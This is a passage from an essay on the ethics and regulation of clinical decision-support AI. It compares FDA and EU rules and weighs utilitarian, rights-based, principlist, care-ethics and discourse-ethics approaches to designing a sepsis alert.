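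In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must not analyse medical images, so the chest X-ray software would not qualify. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), clinicians must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This gives developers a strong reason to make tools explainable. A utilitarian might worry that the exemption also lets developers of explainable tools avoid the FDA's checks on whether those tools work.

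In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It had expected software to offer more than one option, but now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that such software technically remains a regulated product, and Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The phrase matters most when the software is wrong, because a patient whose diagnosis it missed did have another appropriate option.

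The FDA issued the new guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*) call unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not legally binding (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*), but companies rely on it to predict what the agency will do. A day later, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

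None of these rules determines who pays the woman. In a negligence claim, she has to show that someone fell below the standard of care. Product liability is stricter, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. British law has such a rule, but it is unclear whether the rule covers software sold without a physical product.

A new EU directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a developer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. That removes some of the disadvantage of being harmed by software whose workings are opaque. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If software catches 90% of cancers, as its developer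 promised, missing one would probably not make it defective. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

These rules differ in whether a tool's good results for patients in general are enough to satisfy them.

| Rule | What it asks | Are good average results enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit–risk test for devices | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Largely |
| AI Act: accuracy and risk management | Is the system accurate, and are its risks under control? | Partly, since the risks include those to people's rights |
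| AI Act: human oversight | Can a person understand and override the system? | No |
| AI Act: right to explanation | Can the affected person learn the main reasons? | No |
| US exemption | Can the clinician review the basis of the advice? | No |
| Negligence | Did this clinician or hospital take proper care? | No |
| Product liability | Was this product defective, and did it cause the injury? | No |

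A utilitarian can support many of the rules in the lower rows, because explanations, human checks and the threat of damages often lead to better care. The rules conflict with utilitarianism when these measures don't improve care. If trials showed that software reading X-rays caught 90% of cancers when it worked alone and only 87% when doctors could overrule it, a utilitarian would want to let it work alone, at least for that task, but the AI Act would still require human oversight.

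## Would a different ethical theory lead to a different tool?

A rule that requires human oversight even when oversight makes results worse needs some justification other than utility. Several rival theories could justify it, so a designer who started from one of them might build a different tool.

Much of the San Diego sepsis alert would stay the same under a different ethical theory. A doctor with a duty to each patient and anyone who cares about patients' rights need accurate predictions as much as a utilitarian does. All of them would want the hospital to test the model on its own patients, watch for falling accuracy and let nurses overrule it. They would also welcome the 2025 version, which cut false alarms without missing more cases. They would disagree more about whose interests the alert threshold should serve, what the software must never do, who should decide, and what counts as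 success.

### Loyalty to one patient

Many doctors would say they work for the patient in front of them, not for total welfare. A sick person is often frightened and unable to judge the treatment, so it matters that somebody is on their side. Patients would find it hard to trust a doctor who kept asking whether the time spent on them would do more good elsewhere.

Nikolic (2026), in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, builds on the view that medicine exists for the good of the patient. "First, do no harm" cannot literally forbid all harm, because surgeons cut healthy tissue and radiologists kill tumours by blocking their blood supply. Leaving a disease untreated also lets it do damage, so doctors choose between different sets of harms. Nikolic considers the objection that this is just consequentialism applied to medicine, and replies that the same person usually bears the harms and gets the benefits,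 and has agreed to the treatment. The doctor does not sacrifice one patient for another, which is what Rawls objected to in utilitarianism.

For most of the sepsis decision, this duty leads to the same formula. A needless blood test and a late diagnosis would both happen to the same patient, so a loyal doctor would weigh one against the other and get the 9% threshold from the earlier example. The two approaches give different answers once the burden on staff and other patients is counted, which raised the threshold to 14%. A doctor whose patient has an 11% risk would want the alert, but a hospital that has to look after everyone would not send it. If the nurse could check only one person, the check would be worth 0.4 points of utility for this patient and 4.6 for a stranger with a 30% risk. Nikolic's account gives little guidance here because its central case involves only one patient.

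Utilitarians can defend special duties by pointing to their results. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that special duties are a way of dividing up general ones. Patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor gives a small fraction of their time to every patient. This defence also explains why a doctor's duty to their own patients has limits. The doctor should argue for the patient at 11%, but the hospital should set the threshold. A designer could build both roles into the tool by letting each doctor put a few patients on closer watch.

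Critics object that defending a doctor's duty to a patient by its results gets the reason wrong, because a good doctor stays with a dying patient out of loyalty, not to make the hospital run better. On Hare's two-level view, a utilitarian can agree that loyalty is the right motive at the bedside. The harder case is a doctor who could do slightly more good by secretly neglecting a patient. A defence based on results seems to allow the neglect, unless the duty is a rule that holds even in such cases.

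### Human rights

A human-rights approach starts from what everyone needs to pursue a good life, such as basic health, control over their own body and a say in the direction of their life. Because these things matter so much, each person has a claim to them that a larger total benefit to others does not normally override. This protects people who might lose out in a utilitarian calculation because they are unpopular or expensive to help.

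The choice of ethical theory could affect whether a hospital corrects a flaw in its sepsis alert. Kimani (2026) notes in *Care ethics and the transformation of care* that manufacturers validated pulse oximeters mainly on lighter skin, and that the devices overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. An alert that relied on these readings could underestimate those patients' risk. Suppose that correcting the problem would cost £50,000 a year and prevent one death, while spending the same money on nurses would prevent two deaths among all patients. A strict utilitarian would hire the nurses. Someone who believes in a right to equal protection would correct the alert first, because the hospital knows its own equipment is putting one group at extra risk.

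The utilitarian could answer that unequal treatment destroys trust, and that people who distrust a hospital come in too late. If more than one patient a year dies as a result, both approaches support the correction. But only the utilitarian has to show that the effect is that large.

Rights also affect how much a tool may do without a person. If a later version started antibiotics by itself, a rights-based designer would want the model locked, so that the same inputs always gave the same result. The model could keep learning in the background, but the hospital would adopt a new version only after testing it. Many utilitarians would want the same precaution, since a bad update could harm many patients before anyone noticed.

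Appealing to patients' rights does not determine where to set the alert threshold. Any threshold that misses some cases leaves those patients unprotected, so patients can only have a right against *undue* risk. Someone must still decide how much risk is undue, probably by comparing missed cases with false alarms.

### Does rule utilitarianism collapse?

Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a right is something society ought to protect because doing so serves the general good. On this view, rights and special duties are especially important rules. David Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) developed the objection that such rules become equivalent to act utilitarianism as they gain exceptions.

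A rule utilitarian might start with the rule that doctors never treat a competent adult who refuses. If breaking it would do more good in one kind of case, they should prefer a rule with an exception for those cases. The same reasoning adds further exceptions until the rule is to respect refusals unless overriding them would do more good.

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker replies that we should judge rules by what happens when nearly everyone accepts them. People cannot learn a rule with hundreds of exceptions. They misjudge which cases are exceptional, often in their own favour, and everyone else feels less secure. A simple rule can therefore do more good than a complicated one that would be better if people applied it perfectly.

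Software weakens part of this reply, because a program can follow a rule with a thousand exceptions if somebody writes and tests them. But the program's mistakes still matter. In the next example, patients refuse treatment 10,000 times, and treating them by force would do more good in 10 of those cases. A program tries to identify the 10, and it is equally accurate for cases where force would do more good and cases where it wouldn't.

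| Accuracy of the program | Refusals rightly overridden | Refusals wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 or 10 | About 500 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1 |

At 95% accuracy, a rule against forced treatment with no exceptions is clearly better. A utilitarian who still opposes forced treatment at 99.99% accuracy needs a further reason, such as that fear of it would keep people away from hospitals. Someone who thinks patients have a right to refuse would oppose it at any accuracy, whether or not anyone feared it.

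So Hooker's reply keeps utilitarians from recommending forced treatment, at least with any software a hospital is likely to have. But it makes the right to refuse treatment depend on how bad people and programs are at spotting exceptions, which is not what defenders of that right mean by a right. Hare could accept this more easily than a rule utilitarian can, because he never thought rules made acts right.

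### Four principles in a program

Principlism asks doctors to balance autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. A major advantage is that people who disagree about which moral theory is correct can still use it together. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried to put it into software. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment when the decision is ethically difficult.

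The user answers 20 questions about the patient and the treatment. They cover how much longer the patient might live, the likely side effects, whether the patient can make decisions, and how much the patient values length of life compared with quality. The answers feed into a network of 21 points joined by 54 weighted connections. Some points stand for facts about the case and others for principles such as autonomy. The program passes values through the network repeatedly until they settle, then gives a score from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

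To find the weights, the team started with random guesses, kept those that came closest to the right answers, and combined and altered them over many rounds. The answers came from 69 cases, mostly in textbooks. Where a textbook gave no solution, the team's own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. METHAD's recommendations matched these answers in 92% of the cases used for training and 75% of new cases. Apart from mental health, the match on new cases ranged from 92% when a patient refused treatment to 60% when the treatment might be futile. For mental health it was 27%, but there were only three such cases.

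At first, when a competent patient refused a treatment that would do a lot of good, the program's scores were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists', so it was biased towards treating people against their will. Many of its training cases had linked a long, healthy life and few side effects with a recommendation to treat. Meier and colleagues added more cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor, and the scores improved.

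In a tool that learns weights from cases, a large enough benefit can still outweigh a patient's refusal, just as it can when the refusal is represented by a large negative utility. More training cases make this less likely but don't rule it out. A fixed rule would be safer, but Meier and colleagues considered rule-based software and thought it too rigid for cases with many interacting factors. A designer could use both, with a rule for refusals by competent patients and weights for everything else.

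METHAD also leaves out justice, so it can advise on one patient's care but cannot choose between patients. Meier and colleagues explain that libertarians, egalitarians, utilitarians and others disagree about what a fair distribution is, so including the principle of justice would bring back the dispute that principlism was meant to avoid.

METHAD partly resembles a utility function, as a utilitarian might point out, because its weights determine how much of one principle, such as autonomy, to give up for another. But the weights imitate the judgments of ethicists, and a program could agree with every committee without making patients any better off. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) point out that a good decision in diagnostic imaging finds cancer if and only if the patient has it, whereas accuracy is only one of two goals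 in clinical ethics. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) compare METHAD with a model of moral judgment that combines a person's character, the act itself and its consequences.

Principlism would change little about the sepsis alert. Beneficence and non-maleficence correspond to the benefit of a true alert and the harm of a false one. Autonomy would add a place to record a patient's refusal of antibiotics, and justice would add a check on whether the alert misses more cases in some groups than in others.

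### Care that outcome measures miss

Care ethics developed largely from feminist philosophy and starts from the fact that people depend on each other. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides good care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and paying attention to how the person responds. Kimani uses this framework to argue that outcome measures can miss what matters in care, because patients may get effective treatment and still feel that nobody saw them as a person.

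Kimani describes a patient with dementia who becomes calm when a robot detects distress and responds with soothing sounds. The record shows a success, but the robot has replaced somebody who would have tried to find out what was wrong. Kimani also worries that nurses who monitor patients remotely spend less time at the bedside and may gradually lose the ability to notice what the sensors do not measure. The article uses robots as an illustration, and its argument is conceptual, so it does not measure this loss. Noticing still matters for sepsis, because new confusion can be an early sign and a relative may see it before anyone records it.

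A designer who took this seriously would let nurses and families raise an alert whatever the risk score. The alert might also prompt the nurse to see the patient before answering "no suspected infection". The hospital would count deaths and also ask patients whether anyone had listened to them. Duke's system, in which nurses elsewhere in the hospital phone the emergency physicians, would need more of these additions than San Diego's, which alerts a nurse who has just opened the patient's chart.

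Utilitarians can support all of this, because feeling ignored is unpleasant and missed symptoms kill people. The robot is a harder case. If the patient is just as calm and never knows the difference, a utilitarian who counts only pleasure can find no loss. A utilitarian who thinks genuine relationships are good in themselves can object to losing them, but then has to say how good they are.

Suppose a new monitoring system would save two lives a year, worth 10 QALYs each, but take away 1,000 hours of nurses' time at the bedside. On a utilitarian view, the system is worth having unless an hour of that time is worth more than 0.02 QALYs, or about a week of healthy life. Utilitarians could test this by asking patients beforehand how much an hour of a nurse's attention is worth to them, and the answers might favour the system. If a utilitarian who opposed the system instead set the value at eight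 days just to justify rejecting it, that figure would give no independent reason to reject it. Many care ethicists would refuse to put care on such a scale at all.

### Agreement among those affected

Discourse ethics is about how people reach a decision. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* (Lozano, 2026) applies it to clinical decision support, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and others. Under Habermas's two principles, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve it as participants in a discussion and could accept, without coercion, its foreseeable effects on each person's interests. In that discussion, everyone should have an equal chance to speak and to question any claim, and only the better argument should count.

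This approach treats patients as people who can give reasons, not just as sources of data about their own welfare. It also makes it harder for experts to settle a question of values by presenting it as technical. For the sepsis alert, the hospital would bring together nurses, doctors, laboratory staff, people who have had sepsis, bereaved families and patients who received antibiotics they did not need. They would discuss the threshold and the lockout period, and the hospital would have to justify its choice to all of them.

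Lozano also favours tools that help people think through a decision over tools that steer them towards a preset answer. A designer might therefore show the nurse which readings raised the score and what remains uncertain.

Real agreement is hard to get. Unconscious patients and future patients cannot take part. If the families want a 5% threshold and the nurses want 20%, the hospital cannot wait indefinitely, because leaving the alert off is also a decision. Lozano notes that Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, accepted that ideal conditions rarely exist and that people must sometimes act strategically. The theory also leaves the content of the agreement open, and one of Lozano's examples is a self-driving car that applies the utilitarian principle of maximising overall safety.

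A utilitarian has good reasons to hold the same meeting, since it would reveal harms the designers had overlooked and make staff more willing to use the alert. But a utilitarian and Habermas would still disagree if a fully informed group freely settled on a threshold of 20% when 9% would do more good. For Habermas, the agreement would make the threshold legitimate. A utilitarian would treat it as evidence about how bad false alarms are, and might conclude that the group had made a mistake.

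### What participation has changed so far

Some projects already involve clinicians in design, usually to make a tool more usable and not because of a moral theory. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 such studies.

| Part of the design | What participation did |
|---|---|
| Input data | In six studies, clinicians helped identify which variables the model should use |
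| Displays and explanations | In 21 studies, they helped develop or revise them |
| Fit with daily work | They often got developers to adapt the tool to clinical routines |
| Model and algorithm | Developers mostly decided these themselves |
| Fairness and bias | In four studies, participants raised related concerns directly |

Doctors took part in nearly all the projects and nurses in many, while therapists and patients appeared much less often. Some participants only tested the usability of a nearly finished product. Rambach and colleagues warn that such tests can lend legitimacy to decisions developers have already made. At least one team held separate sessions for nurses and doctors to reduce the effect of hierarchy. Five studies reported paying participants or giving them working time to take part. None of the 37 provided systematic evidence of what happened once a tool was in routine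 use, so nobody can yet say whether participation benefits patients.

One of the 37, *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), was about sepsis. The team interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic sepsis alert. The clinicians found it unhelpful because it gave a verdict while they were still working out what might be wrong and ordering tests. The team then built SepsisLab, which shows the patient's risk now and over the next few hours, with a range of uncertainty, and suggests which missing lab test would narrow that range most. Six clinicians who tried the prototype liked it, but the study did not test its effect on patients.

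Lozano recommends roughly this kind of tool, and a utilitarian could arrive at it too, because a test is worth ordering if its result might change the treatment. The problem emerged from interviews, without anyone first agreeing on a theory. But better displays don't settle who sets the alert threshold, the question on which the theories differ most.

### False precision

The last complaint is that the decimal places make the numbers look like measurements. In the opening example, alerting had an expected utility of 94.4 and staying silent had 92.0, but both figures come from utilities that somebody made up. A nurse who saw only the result could easily mistake a value judgment for a fact about the patient.

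Predictions can mislead in a similar way. According to *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, giving individual patients group-based probabilities can lead to false hope or false despair. Nikolic adds that a patient with several illnesses or unusual anatomy may not resemble the people in the original studies. He concludes that weighing harms takes judgment and cannot be reduced to calculation.

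One remedy is to vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. Suppose the benefit of a true alert stays at 20 but people disagree about the harm of a false one.

| Harm of a false alert | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 20% |

Under all of these assumptions, a patient with a 30% risk should trigger an alert and a patient with a 3% risk should not. The decision depends on whose values the hospital uses only for patients in between, such as one with a 12% risk. Giving the threshold as "somewhere between 5% and 20%" is more honest than giving it as 9.1%, and it lets staff see which cases they have reason to argue about.

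Defenders of using numbers reply that leaving them out does not remove the trade-off. Nikolic lists seven things to consider, including how serious and reversible the harm is and what the patient wants, but gives no weights. Two doctors could consider all seven, reach opposite decisions and struggle to find out where they differed. Software cannot leave the weighting open, because it either sends an alert or does not, and its threshold for doing so implies a trade-off even if nobody has worked it out.

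This reply seems right for alert thresholds, as long as the people affected can see the number and get it changed. It is weaker where a number displaces things that nobody has measured, as Kimani fears. Scores can also hide how close a case was. Meier and colleagues point out that a case counts as a disagreement if METHAD gives 0.45 and the ethicists 0.6, but as an agreement if the scores are 0.55 and 1.0, although the second gap is three times as wide. But comparing scores also allowed them to discover their program's tendency to override competent patients. An ethics committee with the same tendency might not have noticed it without scores to compare.
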